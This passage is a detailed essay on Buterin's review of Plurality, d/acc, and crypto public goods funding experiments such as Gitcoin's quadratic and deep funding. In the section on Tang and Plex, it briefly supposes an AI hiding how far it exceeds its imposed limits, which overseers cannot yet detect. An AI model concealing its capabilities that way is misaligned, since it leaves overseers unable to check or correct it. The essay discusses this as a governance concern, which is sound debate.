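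Buterin also admits that in pairwise funding, the amount an attacker can extract grows with the square of the number of accounts, because the number of pairs does. With a budget of $10 per pair, an attacker could extract up to $450 with ten accounts (45 pairs) and up to $49,500 with a hundred (4,950 pairs). If each fake identity cost $100 to create, the attacker with ten would lose money and the one with a hundred would make almost $40,000. Ideally the gain would grow only in proportion to the number of accounts, and Buterin considers finding such a mechanism an open research problem.

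Pairwise funding still needs a way to tell real people from fake accounts. Weyl and Tang distrust systems that depend on one biometric scan, because people can sell their accounts and AI might one day fake an eyeball. They would rather have friends, schools and doctors vouch for a person, so that no single failure ruins the system. Buterin finds this convincing for recovering a lost account, where a bad choice of friends mostly hurts the person who made it. Voting is harder, because a whole community has to agree on who its members are. He also thinks that whether governance works depends about 20% on formal mechanisms and about 80% on the discussion beforehand, which is why he values tools like Polis and Community Notes.

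### Modest goals and radical technology

Buterin's first reservation is that the future in *Plurality* is too much like the present. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10%, add a percentage point to growth and extend life by two decades. Buterin calls these ambitious goals for the next ten years, but he wants a future 10,000 times better. He had a similar reaction to a museum in Tokyo that displayed robots to guide people with disabilities, when he was hoping for technology that would let blind people see. An extra percentage point of growth matters more over a longer period, but even after a century, an economy growing at 3% a year would be only a little more than two and a half times as large as one growing at 2%, far short of a 10,000-fold improvement.

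He reconciles the two by arguing that radical technology will need Plurality to govern it. For instance, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might one day cool it by 1–4°C. Today a few powerful countries would probably decide whether to do it. Under Plurality, several countries could share ownership of part of the environment with bodies that represent nature or future generations.

Buterin then makes a much bigger claim, that Plurality could stop explosive growth from producing runaway leads like those that swept away guilds and extended families in the Industrial Revolution. He thinks it could do this by funding public goods democratically and limiting property rights, so that whoever builds something very powerful owns only part of it. Growth could then be explosive without concentrating wealth and power.

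These policies could spread the gains from ordinary growth, but explosive growth makes them hard to enforce. A court can divide the ownership of a company that obeys the law, but it can do little about a company or foreign government whose AI has already made it stronger than the state. Partial ownership would have to be in place before anyone gained such a lead, and a country that adopted it alone might lose investment to others. A share of the profits is also not the same as a share of control. Publicly funded research is available to everyone, including the leader, who may be able to use it best.

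In 2023 Buterin doubted that rival AIs would keep one another in check. His review is consistent with that doubt, because he now relies on institutions to preserve the balance. But those institutions would have to keep working exactly when the leader was pulling away. His later proposals, for chips that need international permission to run and for dividing a model's weights among countries, are more specific about how to restrain a leader.

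### Better and worse ideas

Weyl and Tang write about combining diverse perspectives, but according to Buterin they have no real notion of some ideas being better than others. He sees a tension here. Other writers who worry about the quality of public decisions want to limit democracy, for example with longer terms of office or more appointed officials. Buterin would rather keep participation open and find a better way to pick out good ideas. He suggests prediction markets, where people who are often wrong lose money, so those who are often right gain influence. When Elon Musk declared civil war in Britain inevitable, bettors on Polymarket put the probability at 3%. Buterin thought even that was too high and bet against it.

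Prediction markets are open to everyone, but they treat $1 million from one person the same as $1 million from a million strangers. To make them fit Plurality better, Buterin would give each person a betting subsidy that nobody else could use. He would also run a discussion like Polis alongside the market, perhaps giving more weight to people with good records. Prediction markets could also be combined with quadratic voting to fund public goods after they have proved useful. Investors would predict in advance which projects will succeed, and quadratic voting would later decide how much each was worth.

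This combination works best for questions with a definite answer. A market can show who was right about a civil war, but not whether a city should protect its taxi drivers. Weyl's objection is more fundamental. A pluralist about methods, he compares knowledge to an ecosystem in which different fields develop side by side, so he would have reason to resist ranking all contributors by their betting records. But his essay doesn't rule out using a market to forecast a particular event.

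### An umbrella with contradictory verdicts

Buterin also complains that Plurality groups unlike claims together, such as "healthy connections between people matter", which is about how to live, and "voting rules should allow for correlation", which is about mechanism design. Someone could use pairwise funding to build a better United Nations and still believe that great art needs a single author. He attributes some of this mixture to the number of contributors. Puja Ohlhaver, for example, wrote the chapters on virtual reality and brain-to-brain communication and much of the material on correlation discounts, and her interests differ from Weyl's and Tang's. He does not regard the mixture as fatal, since nineteenth-century liberalism combined democracy with markets and many people have accepted one without the other. Likewise, Taiwan's success with Polis is weak evidence on whether correlation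 discounts would work.

His last, more serious reservation is that Plurality's principle of favouring groups that bring something different to a society can support opposite conclusions. People could value billionaires for adding variety to a world of similar governments, or active governments for adding variety to a world of similar billionaires. Buterin expects them to choose according to what they already think of billionaires and governments.

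Buterin says large groups can organise around a task, a leader or a set of principles, and he praises principles as the longest-lasting of the three because they keep producing new tasks. Plurality loses some of this advantage when its principles support both sides of a dispute, because its followers cannot then use them to decide what to do next. He therefore recommends Plurality as a source of ideas for designing institutions, alongside other ways of thinking. He would try it first in social media, local government and blockchain communities.

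### What Weyl and Tang say about crypto and d/acc

Buterin thanks both Weyl and Tang for discussing the review with him. Weyl had already criticized crypto in 2022, when he wrote that the usual visions of AI and Web3, the two dominant directions in technology, were at odds with pluralism. Visions of AI tended towards one system for everyone, while visions of Web3, an internet rebuilt on blockchains, tended towards isolated individuals. Like Buterin, Weyl wanted to correct this individualism in crypto. His opinion of d/acc can't be inferred from this criticism, because d/acc did not exist yet.

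Tang has adopted the term d/acc. In March 2025, Hagens asked whether Plurality was a decentralised version of the singularity, a scenario in which AI improves itself beyond human control. Tang replied that it was an acceleration for decentralisation, democracy and defence, and credited Buterin with the name d/acc. Tang said it differs from the singularity because capabilities spread sideways to communities that can steer them. Later that year, Tang spoke directly after Buterin at d/acc Day, an event in Taipei.

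Tang's d/acc has a different emphasis from Buterin's. In September 2025 Tang published *plurality and 6pack care* on the forum LessWrong, proposing many small AIs called *kami*, after the Japanese spirits of particular places. Each would serve one community, with limits on its scope, budget and speed. Tang wrote in the comments that in a d/acc future, one kami might simulate proteins and another help laboratories share knowledge, but none would have the open-ended goal of curing cancer. Buterin also prefers AI as a tool, but he hopes people will eventually merge with superintelligence. Tang's limits seem designed to avoid such a drastic change.

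One commenter objected that an AI without such limits would have a huge advantage over the kami. Tang agreed this was true where attack is easier than defence, and said d/acc was meant to change those conditions. The kami's stability therefore depends on d/acc having already succeeded.

Plex and Tang pursued the point in a published conversation. Plex, who expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless people coordinate or solve hard technical problems, argued that companies would earn more from AI with fewer limits. Tang answered that governments had agreed to phase out Freon, an ozone-damaging CFC, before good substitutes were ready. Plex replied that giving up Freon had cost little, that nobody has held back a technology as valuable as AI, and that hiding how far an AI exceeds its limits is much easier than detecting it. This last point is the strongest, because scientists can measure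 Freon in the air but have no comparable test for an AI's goals. It also applies to Buterin's hope for shared ownership, since people can't share ownership of a system that its builder has hidden.

Tang also told Plex that a more decentralised system is more stable, and called this a core moral assumption of d/acc. Buterin is more cautious, since he thinks decentralisation without strong defences leaves people in constant danger.

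By 2026 Tang was advising the Ethereum Foundation on Plurality. In July Tang discussed AI and crypto at a conference in Tokyo with Ju Chun Ko, an opposition legislator in Taiwan who was the lead sponsor of its AI law (Ko and Tang, 2026). Tang said there that the speed of steering matters more than the speed of acceleration, and proposed four tests for AI and blockchain services: whether people can switch providers, whether they can inspect the rules, whether communities can govern their own version, and whether somebody is answerable when a service breaks. The first test extends the freedom that Buterin liked in Message Checker, where users could refuse one filter without losing the rest.

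Buterin and Tang may be diverging in their political philosophy. Buterin described Plurality as an attempt to reinvent liberalism, while Tang is now combining Plurality with the ideas of Patrick Deneen, a communitarian critic of liberalism. Tang still wants people to be free to leave, so the practical difference may be small.

Tang also sees a direct use for blockchains. Tang's AI agent has an identity on a blockchain and runs on several models, so if a company withdraws one, the agent keeps working and its record survives. Ko and Tang discussed how a public link between the agent and its owner can show who authorised it. That helps with the fourth test, but a court or a community with power over the owner is still needed to make them pay for any damage, which a permanent record cannot do.

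## How far the crypto community has taken up d/acc and Plurality

Buterin doubts that his recommendations change what people do very much. He told 80,000 Hours that when he calls something a good idea in a blog post, people in Ethereum start describing their existing work as part of his vision. He guessed that 10% of the effect was changed behaviour and 90% was new description. A conference that uses the name d/acc is therefore weak evidence of uptake. Funding for defensive projects is better evidence, and a working mechanism is better still because people can measure its results.

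### Conferences and the d/acc name

Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference, held a one-day session on d/acc in Bangkok in November 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists Buterin and Vincent Weisser among the four organisers. The themes included biological, physical and digital defence, neurotechnology, longevity and decentralised AI. The confirmed speakers included Jay Baxter of Community Notes, Juan Benet of the software company Protocol Labs and Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI. The economist Robin Hanson joined Buterin for the closing panel. Buterin called the day the first significant d/acc event, and was most pleased that specialists seemed to enjoy learning about one another's fields.

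The Taipei event where Tang spoke followed in 2025, as did a full d/acc day at Devconnect, another Ethereum conference, in Argentina. In a later article, the wallet company imToken called d/acc a "core narrative" of the Ethereum community. The article's examples were more computers running the network, easier recovery of lost accounts and wider use of zero-knowledge proofs. Ethereum developers were working on all of these before Buterin coined the term, so his complaint applies fairly well to the article.

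### Money for defensive projects

The largest sum connected with d/acc came from a donation of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency with a dog as its mascot. Buterin received a huge quantity of it in 2021 and gave much of it to an Indian Covid relief group. He expected the group to get at most $25 million before the price collapsed, but it raised $470 million. The group spent more than half on India's Covid response and medical infrastructure. Part of the rest, less than $235 million, went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on airborne disease. Balvi supports early detection, research on long Covid, better masks, home tests and air cleaning.

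Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this money had sped up the field "by quite a bit", and he later wrote that several grantees were building successful businesses on open source. These are the donor's own judgements, and he gave no figures for infections prevented or products in use. Balvi is also older than d/acc, and Buterin says he learned about biological defence through Balvi, so the grants probably influenced the philosophy more than the reverse.

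Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, is a clearer case of the 2023 essay changing where money went. Its co-founder Matt Clifford called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world, and in 2024 the incubator started a programme named def/acc. It paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In exchange, it got an option to invest $250,000 in each company, and it would then spend another 12 weeks preparing the companies for outside investors. But Entrepreneur First is not a crypto organisation, and its terms suit defences that companies can sell.

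Crypto companies most readily fund defence that protects their own customers. The MetaMask wallet blocks known scam websites, and the Rabby wallet simulates a transaction before the user approves it and warns about unfamiliar recipients. Blockchain payments are hard to reverse, so wallet makers would have good reason to build these features even if nobody had heard of d/acc. There is less evidence of uptake in other areas. Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were still proprietary.

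### Gitcoin and the Twitter freelancer

Gitcoin has run the longest trial of quadratic funding, which favours projects with many small donors. Its fourth round, in January 2020, offered $200,000 in matching money. By Gitcoin's count, 1,115 people gave $143,642 of their own to 230 projects. The previous round had attracted 477 people and 80 projects.

HackerNoon's *A Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 4* reproduces Buterin's analysis. He thought the technology category, which had $125,000 of the matching money, had worked well. Tornado Cash, a tool that makes Ethereum payments harder to trace, came first with about $31,200, although the Ethereum Foundation had never given it a grant. If it raised that much every two months, it could pay two people $7,800 a month each. Buterin hoped many more people would eventually earn a living this way, as "quadratic freelancers".

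The other $75,000 was for media, and the early leader was a Twitter account, @antiprosynth, which promoted Ethereum and argued with Bitcoin supporters. Its projected match passed $20,000 before donations to other projects brought it down to $11,316. Critics said that tweeting took little work and that many people did it for free. Buterin considered the usual free-market reply, that dozens of people had backed the account with their own money, but found it flawed because donors had no way to oppose a project. The result therefore reflected the enthusiasm of the account's fans. Financial markets have a similar problem when nobody can bet against a stock. Tweeting also publicizes the account, while programmers who maintain Ethereum's software have to find time for publicity.

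He also asked whether the tweets were a public good. Governments pay people to defend them online too, and each presumably thinks it is fighting misinformation. Something that benefits one community may do nothing for the world. Then a promoter of Ethereum Classic, a rival blockchain, entered the round and qualified for $24 of matching money from Ethereum organisations. The amount was trivial, but the case exposed a gap in the theory, because quadratic funding measures how many people value a project and does not specify which public the money should serve.

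### Negative donations

Buterin's remedy was to let people pay to reduce a project's funding. *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, which he posted the day after his review, builds on the rule that *n* votes cost *n*² whether they are for or against. A negative donation therefore subtracts its square root from the sum that the formula squares. If a project has 100 one-dollar donors, one opponent who spends $1 against it cuts its total from $10,000 (100²) to $9,801 (99²), a loss of $199. Buterin warned that mobs are at their worst when they are against something, but he thought the idea was worth trying.

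Gitcoin tried negative donations in its fifth round, which ended in April 2020. According to Buterin's retrospective, *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (HackerNoon, 2020), so few people made them that the effect on the results was negligible. Opposition to them was much stronger, and some donors made a point of giving money to every project that had received one. Gitcoin concedes in its own history of the round that the experiment "didn't fare well".

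Buterin inferred that letting people penalise others can do social harm even when the penalty is deserved. He still thought Gitcoin would need some filter against bad projects, and expected any filter to cause similar trouble. He suggested hiding the negative donations, since many opponents had said they would mind hidden ones less. He had not given up on the idea in a later podcast, transcribed in ChainCatcher's *Green Pill Radio*, where he argued that having no negative feedback was risky. Hardly anyone used negative donations, so the trial cannot show whether they would have improved the allocation, but it does show that opposing a project feels very different from supporting one, even though the formula treats the two alike.

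The influencer problem had meanwhile shrunk without them. Between the two rounds, @antiprosynth's income fell from $13,813 to $5,350, while that of a YouTube channel run by Chris Blec rose from $5,851 to $12,803. Tornado Cash's income dropped by almost three-quarters. Donors had told Buterin that the $13,813 was thanks for years of work and was never meant as two months' salary. That is a fair answer to the charge of overpayment, but it would also make quadratic funding hard to rely on for a living.

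Gitcoin had tried to make recipients' incomes steadier by letting donors spread a gift over several rounds, but only 120 of more than 8,000 contributions used the option. Buterin blamed the payment screens in part, but he also noted that the matching formula could give donors a reason not to split their gifts. Suppose a $10 donation attracts $200 of matching money today. Split into two gifts of $5, it would attract $141 in each round, or $282 in total, if equally many people gave both times. But if a donor expects most others to give only in the current round, her second gift might attract only $5 of matching money, so she does better to give the full $10 now.

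### Fake accounts and collusion

Quadratic funding also pays too much when donors get something in return for their gifts. In Gitcoin's fourth round, a participant offered his donors rewards after a Gitcoin team member mistakenly approved the plan. Gitcoin then banned money and products as rewards but tolerated informal thanks. Buterin thought this was reasonable, though he noted that it made Gitcoin a central arbiter. The fifth round brought much larger attempts at collusion, when Gitcoin still relied on GitHub accounts to identify people.

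By the fourteenth round, Gitcoin had far more donors and far more fraud. *GR14 Governance Brief* classes 16,073 of the 44,886 contributors (36%) and 27% of all contributions as suspect, and puts the fraud prevented at $879,000. Many of the suspect accounts belonged to "airdrop farmers", who donate from several accounts hoping that projects will later reward supporters with free tokens. The counts are estimates, and according to the brief, Gitcoin had fewer human evaluations to check them against.

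Gitcoin's twentieth round, which had a $1 million matching pool, combined an automated detector of fake accounts with a form of correlation discount, according to Gitcoin's *Evolving Together*. The discount is the most direct use of Plurality's voting theory in crypto, but Gitcoin adopted it because fake accounts tend to donate alike. Weyl and Tang hope to use it more broadly, to reward agreement across social groups.

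Neither tool prevents real people from selling their support. To prevent that, Buterin favours MACI, a system that encrypts donations and keeps donors from proving to anyone else where their money went, so a briber cannot check whether he got what he paid for. But honest donors cannot prove where they gave either, and public credit is one reason people give. Buterin suggested publishing each person's total while keeping the individual gifts secret.

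### Retroactive and deep funding

Quadratic funding rewards publicity even when donors are honest. Contributors to *Beyond QF quadratic funding*, a discussion on Gitcoin's forum, complain of a "popularity contest" and a "shill fest". Buterin accepts much of this, writing that applications people see every day get money while the little-known code behind them may get none. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* argues that these and other drawbacks make the method generally unattractive to philanthropists.

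Retroactive funding pays projects after they have proved useful. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, lets a fairly small group of expert "badge holders" decide which projects to pay. Projects therefore have less need to campaign but benefit more from knowing a badge holder personally. Other networks have copied the approach, and the payments platform Drips announced that the storage network Filecoin would distribute $1.6 million this way in January 2025.

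Gitcoin, one of Ethereum's funding experiments, had delivered about $50 million by around its twelfth round. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, puts the total from Gitcoin, Optimism and a third programme, Octant, at more than $150 million. They add that six years of experiments have not settled when to release money, whose preferences to count or how to measure what the money achieved. The measurement problem matters most here, because without a measure of results the $150 million shows only that people were willing to run these mechanisms.

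Buterin's latest attempt is deep funding, in which jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Jurors make comparisons because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates the comparisons the jurors have not made, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' judgments determine how the money is split.

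Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* reports that in one trial, about 40 jurors made 629 comparisons covering 45 collections of code. The winning model produced a guide for dividing funds among three groups of Ethereum developers. The organisers had chosen 44 of the 45 collections because of their connection with those groups, so the trial could rank projects already linked to the groups but could not discover neglected projects outside them.

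### Circles, Starknet and Polis

Buterin's review of *Plurality* mentions other Ethereum projects that resemble the book's ideas, including Circles, a currency meant to provide a basic income. Anyone can open any number of accounts, and each creates one coin an hour, but people accept coins only from accounts linked to them through a chain of trust. Coins from a group of fake accounts are therefore worthless until a real person vouches for one of the accounts. This avoids a central register of people but shifts the risk of fraud to those who trust too easily.

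Starknet, another network built on Ethereum, used several categories of eligibility when it gave away tokens, and many recipients qualified under more than one. Buterin likes the principle because it treats membership as a matter of degree. A person with a long record in several roles can receive more than a newcomer, and no single test decides who counts as human. He describes the design of both projects but does not report how much fraud they prevented. He offers even less evidence on Polis, mentioning only "some experiments within the Ethereum community" in passing. The Uber consultation in Taiwan is much better documented, with the votes, the statements and the government's response all on record.

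### Gitcoin adopts the name

In early 2026 Gitcoin's managers considered retiring the existing form of Gitcoin Grants, the programme that had made quadratic funding famous. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026), a draft for community feedback, proposed replacing it with a year devoted to d/acc. Three to five smaller campaigns would each address one part of the field, starting in May. Gitcoin would select the entrants, pay them as they reached milestones and require them to report their results. A committee, a council of experts or a vote with an expert filter would govern the process.

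The plan addresses real weaknesses, especially the lack of measured results, but it adopts d/acc's name while moving away from Plurality's open participation. It also aims to give Gitcoin "upside in the things that we fund", for example through loans that convert into shares. Quadratic funding was invented for projects that benefit everyone and earn nothing, and such projects can't offer a financial return. One commenter read the plan as offering only $150,000 in matching money, against more than $1 million in operating costs for the year.

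A few months earlier, Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki had described a similar shift across Ethereum in *Reforming ETH Public Goods Funding in 2026+* (2025). He expected funding to rely less on "vibes" and more on verifiable evidence of which projects others depend on. He noted that ordinary grants continued alongside the newer mechanisms.

### Objections from within crypto

Many people came to crypto to get away from governance, and Gitcoin's history partly supports them. Its neutral formula ended up needing identity checks, rules on rewards and, in the 2026 proposal, a selection panel. Buterin replies that maintaining a network takes a different ideology from creating it. This argument is strong for shared software but weaker as a defence of any particular panel.

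Advocates of network states would rather leave a bad system and start another. Buterin thinks they will need Plurality too, since a new community has to govern itself, deal with its neighbours and get along with the country it is in. He also values such communities as places to test d/acc tools. At Edge City, a temporary community in Chiang Mai that grew out of an earlier one, Zuzalu, residents tried an app that finds people's common interests while keeping their data encrypted. But people who chose to attend are easier to please than the residents of a whole city, and they can leave if the experiment fails.

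A commentator for Unchained found it easy to see d/acc as "a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism" already typical of Ethereum, and meant this kindly. Buterin himself calls d/acc an extension of crypto's values to other technologies, so he would probably accept part of the description. Ethereum's developers already believed in decentralisation, but to follow d/acc's preference for defence they would also have to turn down some decentralised projects.

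Buterin says some adopters of d/acc leave out defence. A few openly describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and many more are enthusiastic about decentralised AI without thinking enough about protection. He objects that their approach has no good answer to the risk of AI disempowering humans in general. Yet an event he helped to organise in Bangkok included decentralised AI on its programme, so the d/acc label alone does little to distinguish defensive work from general enthusiasm for decentralised AI.

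The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* traces the problem to incentives. d/acc relies on its followers to build only the right technologies and to admire others who do, perhaps for centuries, but incentives often shape what a culture admires. Buterin conceded to 80,000 Hours that good ideas need "teeth" and that people who care about the goals must apply them, though he added that this is true of any ideology. Crypto's airdrop farmers are a small example of the difficulty. They used thousands of accounts to take part in public goods funding in the hope of being paid.
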